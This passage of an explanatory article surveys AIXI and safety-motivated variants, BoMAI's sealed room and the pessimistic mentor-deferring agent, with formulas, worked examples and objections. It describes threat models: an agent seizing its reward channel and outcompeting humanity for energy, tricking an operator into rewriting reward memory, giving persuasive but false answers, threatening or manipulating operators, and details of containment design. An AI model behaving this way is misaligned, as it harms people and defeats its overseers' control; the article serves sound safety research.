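# Boxed myopic, pessimistic and knowledge-seeking agents, and whether they can be built with neural networks

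## Universal agents and why their designers wanted safer versions

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theory about what an ideal learning agent would do with unlimited computation. Its central example is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and described at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI chooses its actions by weighing every computable account of the world it might be in, and no computer can run it. Since 2011, theorists in the same tradition have proposed variants meant to be safe by design and have supported them with proofs. But most AI systems that people build are neural networks, which learn differently. This leaves open how far a safety proof about an uncomputable agent still applies when a neural network takes its place.

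### Learning from reward

All of these agents grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of how to act well in an unknown environment, guided only by a numerical score called the reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks better so far may never learn that the other one is better, but each patient used to test the other treatment may get the worse drug.

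In Hutter's formal version, the agent outputs an action in each cycle, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to an action. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

Much practical work assumes for simplicity that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. Jan Leike points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this assumption fits ordinary life badly. For example, a shopper in a supermarket cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them. Universal agents therefore use history-based world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the whole history and the agent's next action.

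The agent does not start out with one world-model. It starts with a list of them and a prior, which is a set of weights that add up to one and express how plausible each model is before any evidence comes in. After each cycle the agent updates the weights, and the updated weights are its posterior. In the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, slightly simplified, with $h$ for the history, $a$ for the action, $e$ for the observation and reward that follow, and $\nu$ for a world-model with weight $w(\nu)$, the two rules are

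$$\xi(e \mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h,a), \qquad w(\nu \mid hae)=w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h,a)}{\xi(e \mid h,a)}.$$

The left-hand formula defines the Bayesian mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of all the models' predictions. The right-hand formula updates the weights. A model gains weight if it gave what happened a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

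For example, an agent might have two world-models of a button. In model A, a press brings a reward with probability 0.9, and in model B, with probability 0.3. The prior gives each model a weight of 0.5, so the mixture predicts a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the reward comes, A's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. The table covers two rewarded presses followed by one unrewarded press.

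| Presses so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mixture's probability that the next press pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| reward | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| reward, reward | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| reward, reward, nothing | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

One failure undoes most of the effect of two successes, because a failure is seven times as likely under B as under A, while a success is only three times as likely under A as under B.

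### AIXI

AIXI is what results when the list contains every computable environment, with each one written as a program. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(p,q).$$

Here $q$ ranges over all programs that, given the agent's past actions, print exactly the observations and rewards it has received, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. Similarly, $p$ ranges over all policies that agree with the agent's past actions and take action $a$ now. $V(p,q)$ is the total reward from this cycle to the end of the agent's life if policy $p$ is run in environment $q$.

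The agent keeps every program that fits the past, gives short programs more weight than long ones, works out how much reward each possible plan would earn in each remaining program, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest weighted total. The factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior, a numerical form of Occam's razor. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Keeping only the programs that fit the past is the Bayesian update, because each program gives every observation a probability of either one or zero.

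Programs cannot be added up one by one because there are infinitely many of them. The deeper obstacle is that some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. Even after waiting a billion steps for a program's next output, an agent still does not know whether to rule that program out. Leike proves the stronger result that no algorithm can make successive guesses at AIXI's action that are certain to settle on the right one. An algorithm does exist whose guesses are certain to settle on an action with expected reward within a small margin of the best, but nobody watching it can tell when it has settled.

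Hutter also constructed a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. It needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^{l}$ steps to choose one action. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it has to run about $10^{30}$ programs per action. It also needs a still larger one-time computation to search through candidate proofs that the programs' estimates of their future reward are not too high. Hutter expected this agent to approach AIXI as the limits grow, but according to Leike it does not.

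Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike's results make that claim hard to maintain, because AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on its prior. The prior depends on program length, which varies with the programming language, and Leike shows that a badly chosen language can lock AIXI into a poor policy permanently. The construction puts heavy weight on worlds in which any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a little reward, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers that this belief is wrong. Leike concludes that AIXI is best treated as a "descriptive rather than prescriptive" model, an abstraction of a capable agent that leaves out the computational details. It seems right to treat its safer variants the same way, at least to begin with. A theorem about one of these variants can also depend on the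 prior as heavily as AIXI's behaviour does.

### Why a reward maximiser would seize its reward

AIXI's formula represents what its designers value only through rewards. They intend the reward to measure how well the agent does some task, but the agent maximises whatever reward it receives. Reward intervention means gaining control of the process that delivers reward instead of doing the intended task.

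In practice, the process that produces the reward is usually a piece of software. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number. It notes that a reward-maximising agent may have an incentive to alter the program's code or its output. If people train the program on human feedback, the agent could also raise its reward by influencing the people who give that feedback. A biological precedent is Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, in which they put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The field took the word "wireheading" from this experiment.

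In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain why an agent would come upon the idea unprompted. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two world-models fit everything the agent has ever seen: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera sees. Both give the same probability to every past observation, so the update rule multiplies their weights by the same factor each time, and no amount of ordinary experience can correct the agent. If the prior gives the box model 0.8 and the camera model 0.2, the posterior is the same after a million cycles.

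The agent can tell the two models apart with an experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, and receives the number on the paper as its reward. The weight of the box model drops to zero, and from then on the agent plans to maximise the number the camera records. It needs no built-in curiosity to try this, because it maximises expected total reward. Running the test raises that total if it loses the agent little reward and might open a route to a reward of 1 in every future cycle.

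The agent is dangerous to people because it can always make the camera slightly more likely to keep detecting a 1, by guarding it against asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, and each precaution takes energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete humanity for all usable energy.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter observed that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers for reward, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. But he thought AIXI would "probably resist" the hacking, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because it was unlikely to help its long-term survival. The comparison holds only if seizing the reward shortens the agent's life, which nothing in AIXI's formula implies. An agent that takes over the reward channel and then defends it gets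 both the reward and a long life.

The later argument rests on assumptions presented as plausible rather than proven. The agent must be able to reach its own feedback, it must not start out nearly certain of the box model, the test must sacrifice little reward, and the agent must plan far enough ahead for a fortress to be worth building. For people to lose everything, the agent must also be able to overpower them. A designer can avoid the argument's conclusion by making one of these assumptions false, and the proposals in the following sections all try to do this. One makes the agent care only about reward earned within a short, sealed period. Another makes the agent assume the worst about its own actions and leave the choice to a trusted human when the worst looks bad. A more radical proposal replaces reward with knowledge, so that the agent tries to learn about its world and has no reward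 signal to capture.

### What the proofs take for granted

Theorems about such agents typically assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the world-models the agent considers. Under this assumption, a classic result that Meulemans and colleagues restate guarantees that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth with probability one, even in a world that keeps changing. Convergence is also quick, because the total prediction loss is bounded in proportion to the logarithm of one over the true model's prior weight. The bound for an agent that gave the true model a prior weight of one in a million is only twice as large as for an agent that gave it one in a thousand.

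But the theorem covers only predictions about what follows from the actions the agent actually takes. An agent can predict the results of its own routine perfectly and still be wrong about everything that would happen if it acted differently.

Leike calls realizability a rather weak assumption for an agent whose list contains every computable environment. The assumption becomes strong when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI is not computable, so a world with a second AIXI in it is not on AIXI's list. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same difficulty for any two Bayesian agents that model each other. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's list changes how the first agent acts. The first agent's new policy may then be missing from the second agent's list, and adding it there changes how the second agent acts. Leike's thesis constructs a class of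 policies that includes the policies of the agents using it, but this requires special machinery, and an arbitrary list of models does not have this property.

Many of the results are also asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens in the limit of infinite time but not how long it takes to get close to that limit. The best known is asymptotic optimality, which means the agent's expected future reward converges to that of the best policy. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI itself lacks this property, because it may stop exploring too early. Other agents have it, but an asymptotically optimal agent can still make serious mistakes for any finite length of time.

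The gap matters most where there are traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone. Hutter gives the starkest case, in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, with reward 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, with reward 0 in every later cycle, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which action leads where. No agent can do well in both versions of that world. An agent that lands in hell still counts as asymptotically optimal, because even the best policy earns nothing from there. Leike therefore has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to derive any bound on the reward lost along the way from asymptotic optimality. Video games satisfy this assumption because a player who loses starts again, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot recover. Leike remarks that some mistakes have to be avoided without a single training example.

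An agent needs some measure of its own ignorance to avoid a mistake it has never made. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can remove it, unlike uncertainty from randomness in the world. The button example contains both kinds. After one rewarded press, the mixture predicts the next reward with probability 0.75. Part of the doubt is about which model is right, and further presses will settle that. The rest comes from randomness, since even an agent certain of model A would go unrewarded one time in ten.

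### What a neural network has instead

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. These are different from the weights a Bayesian agent gives its models. Training usually starts from random values. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. Training produces one set of weights, with no explicit list of hypotheses, no stated prior, and no record of how plausible the rejected alternatives were.

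Suppose a network trained on the button outputs 0.75. The Bayesian agent's 0.75 was an explicit weighted average, with three quarters of its belief on a model that predicts 0.9 and one quarter on a model that predicts 0.3. The network's 0.75 might reflect the same uncertainty, or it might describe a button known to give a reward three times in four. There is something to learn, and a reason for caution, only in the first case, but the network's output is the same in both.

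Some neural networks learn to act without a world-model. The deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, directly estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It reached 75 per cent of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 games. When Leike compared approaches in 2016, such networks easily outperformed the working approximations of AIXI, but he knew of no proof that their learning converges. Agents built on large language models do start with a predictor, trained on enormous amounts of text. But developers then typically train them further with reinforcement learning that, as Meulemans and colleagues describe it, uses the predictor as a starting point for the policy rather than as a model for planning.

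A rule like "take the worst case over the models that hold most of the posterior" is precisely defined for a Bayesian agent, but an engineer can't apply it to a trained network without first deciding what will stand in for the models and their posterior weights. The theorem carries over only to the extent that these substitutes behave like the originals.

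## The boxed myopic agent

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a universal agent that counts only the reward it can earn before a door opens. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced the design, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) revised its prior and added two variants. No computer could run BoMAI, and Cohen and his colleagues compare its role to that of minimax, the idealised game-playing method that came before AlphaZero. They wanted an agent that would do any rewarded task at least as well as a person but be "unambitious", meaning that no particular change to the outside world would help it get reward.

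### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, called the box, which has one door. A person called the operator sits inside. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these steps. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room.

The operator can open the door early by pressing a button, but before the door opens, the software completes the episode by filling every remaining step with an empty observation and a reward of 0. The agent can earn a total reward of at most 10 in a ten-step episode, or at most 6 if the operator leaves after the sixth step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and starting it locks the door again.

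The agent is myopic, meaning that it chooses each action only for its effect on reward within the current episode. It can change the outside world only through the operator, who cannot act there until the door opens. By then the episode is over and the operator has given all of the episode's rewards. BoMAI therefore lacks AIXI's reason to fortify its reward channel, because any building work would start too late to affect the rewards it is trying to maximize.

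The operator is there to score the agent's work, not as a safeguard. Cohen and colleagues point out that an automatic scorer would be enough for simple tasks, and that a person is needed only because nobody knows how to write a program that scores a research proposal or an argument.

### Planning and exploration

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior weight and follows the policy with the highest expected reward in that model over the episode. AIXI instead averages over all its models. In the button example, model A had a weight of 0.56 after two rewards and one failure, so BoMAI would plan as if A were certain. This ignores the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct, but it simplifies the safety argument, because it requires showing only that one model is harmless.

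The agent relies on a second person, the mentor, to explore. In some episodes the mentor chooses every action. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post about an earlier draft, Cohen explained that the cleverer exploration methods he had considered were unsafe because they put no limit on the agent's curiosity. An agent using them, he wrote, "has to try killing everyone just to check" that doing so does not bring reward.

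How often the mentor takes over depends on how much the agent expects to learn. BoMAI has a posterior over world-models and another over policies that the mentor might be following. Let $w$ be its current weight on a pair of world-model $\nu$ and mentor policy $\pi$, and $w'$ its weight after one mentor-led episode. The information gain and the probability of exploring are

$$\mathrm{IG}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w'(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w'(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu,\pi)}\right],\qquad p_{\mathrm{exp}}=\min(1,\ \eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}).$$

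The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new weights have moved from the old ones. The expectation is over what the agent currently thinks might happen in the episode, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

Suppose an episode is a single press of the button, the agent already knows the mentor will press it, and $\eta$ is 1. With models A and B at 0.5 each, the expected information gain is 0.30 bits, so the mentor takes over with probability 0.30. After two rewarded presses, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the expected gain is 0.12 bits, and the probability falls to 0.12 because the agent has less left to learn from the mentor.

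### Why it comes to match the mentor

All the results about BoMAI's ability assume realizability, meaning that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the environments and policies that BoMAI considers. The authors say this assumption makes the agent so intractable, because its models have to include one of the entire world.

The limited exploration theorem puts a ceiling on the exploration probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that the mentor controls episode $i$, then

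$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^{\,2}\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and $w(\mu)$ and $w(\pi^h)$ are the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Since $p_i$ is at most $\eta$ times the information gain from exploring, $p_i^2$ is at most $\eta$ times $p_i$ times that gain. This product is at most $\eta$ times what the agent expects to learn in the whole episode. The sum of this expected learning over all episodes cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty, which is finite. The denominator is there because the agent calculates its expectations from its own mixture of beliefs, which gives the true environment and policy only a small weight.

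The theorem does not guarantee that the mentor's work ever ends. If the probability of needing the mentor in episode $i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to less than 2, yet the mentor would be needed about 14 times in the first million episodes and could still be needed in any later one. The bound can also be very large, because it grows with one over the true model's prior weight, whereas the bound on prediction loss in the previous section grew only with the logarithm of that quantity. If the true environment starts with a weight of one in a million and the mentor's policy with one in a thousand, the bound is a billion times $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.

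Cohen and colleagues then prove that the predictions of BoMAI's chosen model converge to the truth, both for episodes the mentor controls and for episodes the agent controls. For the agent's episodes, this follows from an earlier result of Hutter's about predicting sequences. The argument for the mentor's episodes is newer. If the chosen model kept mispredicting these episodes by some margin $\varepsilon$, observing another one would have a high enough chance of shifting the posterior to keep the expected information gain away from zero. The exploration probability would then stay above some positive level. But it goes to zero by the limited exploration theorem, so an error of that size cannot keep recurring.

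That positive level can be tiny. In the proof it is $\tfrac12\,\eta\,z^3\,\varepsilon\,(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon})^2$, where $z$ is the lowest posterior weight the truth ever has. With $\eta=1$, $z=0.01$ and an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about one in eight billion. The proof therefore does not rule out an agent that is badly wrong about the mentor's episodes and still hardly ever asks for one. The authors note that the agent cannot work out how its expected information gain relates to its actual error.

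The paper uses the accuracy of BoMAI's predictions to show that, in the limit, its expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's, a result it calls human-level intelligence. BoMAI chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, so that prediction is at least as high as the one for the mentor's policy. If the predicted reward for each policy is off by at most 0.01, the agent can trail the mentor by at most 0.02, and this margin shrinks to zero as the predictions improve. The paper also argues, as speculation, that BoMAI will do far better than a person, because people learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them.

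### The memory-cell model

The informal argument for the sealed room is about how the world actually works, but the agent acts on a model it has to learn. A model that predicts accurately is not necessarily safe.

A computer stores each reward in memory, and somebody could change that memory later. The ordinary world-model treats the reward as the number the operator enters, while the memory-cell model treats it as the number a particular cell finally holds, possibly long after the operator has left. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen equally well, like the box and camera models in Cohen and Hutter's story. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that will rewrite the cell.

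In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen admitted that it took him months to notice this kind of model. A causal diagram of the room makes the design look safe because it shows no route from the outside world back to the current episode's rewards. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties in a causal diagram do not by themselves show that an agent will behave well.

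The prior has to distinguish the two models because experience cannot. Cohen's posted draft used a prior that penalised computing time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a model could avoid this penalty with a few extra bits of program. It could compute its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance, at a stage where the prior did not penalise computing time, and store them in a table. Cohen accepted the point, and the published version penalises memory instead.

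### Making the outside world expensive

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to fixed rules. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It has two more tapes for working memory, one with $\ell$ cells and one of unlimited length.

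During an episode, the machine can read actions and write rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape, so it has to calculate everything within $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot write output.

This favors a model that treats the outside world as frozen during each episode. Such a model uses its $\ell$ cells to simulate the room and the operator, then uses the unlimited tape to update the rest of the world after the episode. Waiting doesn't make it less accurate, because the box keeps the agent from affecting the outside world until the episode ends. The memory-cell model has to output a reward during the episode, and that reward depends on what the operator will do after leaving. It therefore has to fit simulations of both the room and those later events into its $\ell$ cells.

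The prior multiplies a model's weight by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each of these cells. (This factor is $\beta$ in the paper.) If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the memory-cell model needs ten more cells than the ordinary one, its prior weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times smaller, other things being equal. As long as both models predict equally well, the ratio stays at 1,024 to 1 and BoMAI never chooses the memory-cell model over the ordinary one.

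A machine can also store information in its internal state. Cohen and colleagues accounted for this in 2021 by defining a model's space as $\ell+\log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of internal states. They used the logarithm because doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one extra cell.

### The assumption and the safety theorem

The authors need to define precisely when a world-model is harmless. A world-model is only a program, so nothing in it literally causes or results from real events. They therefore start from features of the real world, such as the number the operator has just entered. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its reward output has the same probability distribution as that feature would have in reality. The model is benign if the feature does not depend on outside events that actions in the same episode have caused. A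 model of the operator's number is therefore benign, but a model of the memory cell's later contents is not. The authors say that defining "features of the real world" mathematically would be an enormous project, and they assume only that someone could do it in principle.

They also call a model $\varepsilon$-accurate if, given the history so far and the agent's actual policy, its probabilities for all future events differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more space than $\mu$, the perfectly accurate model. The intuition is that simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

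After some point, BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode, with a probability that approaches one as $\lambda$ approaches zero. This is the Eventual Benignity theorem, and its proof combines three facts.

| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Realizability | After some episode, the chosen model is always $\varepsilon$-accurate |
| A small enough $\lambda$ | After some episode, the chosen model probably never uses more space than $\mu$ |
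| Space Requirements Assumption | Any $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more space than $\mu$ |

Suppose BoMAI kept choosing models that were not benign. Once the first two facts hold, such a model would be $\varepsilon$-accurate and would use no more space than $\mu$. But by the assumption it would use more space than $\mu$, which is a contradiction. The assumption depends on the physical box. If information could leave the room and affect the reward within the same episode, even the perfectly accurate model would not be benign, and the assumption would be false. The proof also requires that nobody tampers with the computer while it runs the algorithm.

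The fact about $\lambda$ needs its own proof, because evidence could in principle outweigh any fixed penalty. The proof combines all the models that use more space than $\mu$ into one weighted average. By Hutter's earlier result, the probability that this average keeps returning to a $c$-fold lead over $\mu$ in predicting the data is at most $1/c$. If $\lambda$ is so small that $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the combined weight of these models, the probability that they keep regaining the highest weight is below $1/c$.

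A factor of 0.5 is far too large for this. If the part of the 2019 prior that does not depend on memory gives the true program a share of one in a million, $\lambda$ has to be about $10^{-8}$ to push the chance of failure below 1 per cent. At $\lambda=0.5$, the larger rival programs together start with more weight than the true program, so the proof gives no guarantee.

The penalty also lowers the prior weight of accurate models. If an accurate model of the room needs even a thousand cells, enough to store about 125 characters of text, then $\lambda=0.5$ gives it a prior weight below $10^{-300}$. The bound on exploration has this weight in its denominator, so the bound is enormous, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes it larger still. The agent may learn much faster than the bound requires, but the theorem about the mentor's workload gives the weakest guarantee at the small values of $\lambda$ where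 the safety theorem is strongest.

### Evidence from a leaderboard

The Space Requirements Assumption is partly an empirical claim. Cohen and colleagues tested a simpler claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. Their data came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks with a public leaderboard of agents. For each task, they selected the neural-network agent with the smallest memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer, and environment size by the number of variables that describe the environment's state.

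| Task | State variables | Widest hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to go with wider networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across the ten tasks. But the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of state variables, and their networks differ fourfold in width, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size.

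The authors call this evidence preliminary. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of variables is then a poor measure of size. They also left out several other tasks that had no suitable agent. Nobody checked whether a narrower network would have done as well. The ten environments are also separate, whereas the assumption is about a room compared with the same room plus the world around it. The authors name this comparison as the next step and say they found no existing data on it.

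The intuition also supports only part of the assumption. A model can fail to be benign because it tracks the outside world or because its reward output matches no recognisable feature of reality, and the argument about simulating extra events gives a reason to expect only the first kind to be large. Some of Cohen's prizes went to objections about stranger models, such as a short program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants predict BoMAI's observations in order to influence it. Another prize went to David Krueger for the idea that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events, in which case simulating the outside world might take less extra memory than the intuition suggests. These objections concerned the earlier prior, but the new assumption has to exclude the same models, and the leaderboard has no bearing on them.

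### Building the room

Cohen and colleagues also sketch a physical design, which they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box, which is inside a second concrete box, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next. A Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves, surrounds the whole structure. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot touch the machine. The operator enters text by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass, and opens the door by blocking another beam. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure.

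The box is meant to keep the information that escapes during an episode below a chosen number of bits. Vibration is the main difficulty, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. The design would cancel most of the vibration in this support and hide the rest under random noise. The analysis also covers signalling with neutrinos, of which a person's body blocks about one every few years. The argument assumes that information can travel only as light, particles, vibrations or gravitational waves, and that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes.

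### Objections and replies

The safety theorem shows that the chosen model stays benign after some point, but it doesn't establish when that point comes or limit what the agent does in earlier episodes. The authors reply informally that BoMAI should soon learn that it gets no reward once the door opens, especially if mentors demonstrate this on purpose. They expect it to learn this simple fact long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but no theorem shows that the agent will learn these things in that order.

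Cohen considered having the mentor control a long run of episodes at the start. This can remove some of the risk, but the agent can learn the results of its own policy only when it is in control. So however long the mentor stays, the agent's model may still be inaccurate for a period afterwards. Cohen thought that during this period the agent, much like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it were confused.

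One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that a theorem about behaviour in the limit needed special machinery for memory. Each time the agent acted on a plan to corrupt its memory, the rival models would make different predictions and the wrong one would lose weight. This could happen only finitely often, so even a much simpler design would eventually stop. Cohen replied that he wanted the agent to become safe without having to behave dangerously first. The proof achieves this because the penalty counts against the memory-cell model even if that model is never tested. But the theorem does not cover anything before the crucial episode, so this advantage over the simpler design is an argument for the method and not part of the guarantee.

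The agent can also earn reward with answers that are persuasive but wrong. Christiano observed that the design produces answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Wei Dai, another prize-winner, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because the episode and its rewards end if the operator leaves for hospital. Cohen conceded that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

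The authors do not regard deception of this kind as dangerous, and they think people can adjust the set-up until it works. If one proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can ask in a later episode for the best argument against the next proposal, becoming better judges as they go. Wei Dai objected that the counter-argument might be just as misleading, so the operators would have to search an exponentially growing tree of arguments by hand. Cohen agreed that the search was exponential, but he expected the operators to become more likely to reject bad reasoning than good.

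The 2021 paper proposes two variants to address the same problem. One puts two agents in the room to argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other replaces reward with a score for how well the operator predicts real events after talking to the agent. To keep it from trying to rig those events, the agent has to predict the record of what happened as if its actions could not affect that record.

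Cohen and colleagues take threats more seriously. BoMAI could demand high reward and threaten harm outside the room, and since it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the harm. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. They add that a threat of global catastrophe would probably not be its most believable one. Their reply works if the operator knows about the threat, but not if the operator carries out a harmful plan unknowingly, a possibility they also mention.

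Wei Dai raised a related worry that an agent seeking the operator's approval might talk the operator into a persuasive and harmful set of ideas, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely because nothing would push the agent towards ideas that did damage outside. He suggested adding a second person to watch for signs of manipulation and end the episode if any appeared. Wei Dai answered that each redesign after a failure gives the agent another chance to find a catastrophic form of manipulation. They did not agree, and the theorem does not settle the question, because the agent's world-model can be benign even if the operator leaves the room believing disastrous ideas.

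## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

BoMAI's safety argument depends on its sealed room, and most useful work happens outside one. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed an agent that acts in the open world, without a box or episodes. It judges every plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible, and at any step it can defer to a mentor, letting the mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers already know to be safe. The aim is to avoid failures that nobody has described in advance, since designers cannot list every bad outcome for an agent to avoid in a complicated world.

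### Planning for the worst plausible case

Like AIXI, the agent keeps a posterior over world-models and updates it after every observation. It ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, the pessimism level, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. It then scores each policy by the lowest value the policy has in any of these models, and follows the policy with the highest score:

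$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of top models, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. Value is expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that earned 0.5 at every step would have a value of 0.5.

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual road or a shortcut it has never tried, and has three world-models.

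| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the shortcut | Value of the usual road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Runner-up | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Disaster model | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

AIXI would average the shortcut's value over the models, get 0.866, and take the shortcut. At β = 0.95, the robot needs to consider only the two most probable models, which together have 0.97 of the posterior probability. The shortcut's worst value in them is 0.8, so the robot tries it. At β = 0.98, the robot must also consider the disaster model, which lowers the shortcut's worst value to 0, so it stays on the usual road.

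A model's weight affects only whether it is included in the set. Once included, the disaster model rules out the shortcut with a weight of 0.03 just as it would with 0.3. At any β below 0.90, the set contains only the leading model, so the robot plans from a single model, as BoMAI does.

The paper's algorithm for the agent checks every possible future up to a planning horizon. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and the agent tolerates an error of 0.01 in its values, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with eight possible combinations of action, observation and reward per step, the algorithm would check more than $10^{414}$ futures to choose one action.

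### When the mentor takes over

Pessimism alone would keep the robot on its usual road forever, even if the shortcut were excellent. The agent therefore needs a way to learn about new actions without choosing them itself.

At each step it draws one world-model at random, with probability equal to the model's posterior weight. It also keeps a posterior over the policies the mentor might be following, which it updates only when the mentor acts, and draws one policy from that. Let $X$ be the value of the drawn policy in the drawn world-model, $Y$ the agent's own best worst-case value, and $Z$ a random positive number, for example one between 0 and 2. The agent defers if

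$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0.$$

The usual name for drawing from the posterior in this way is Thompson sampling.

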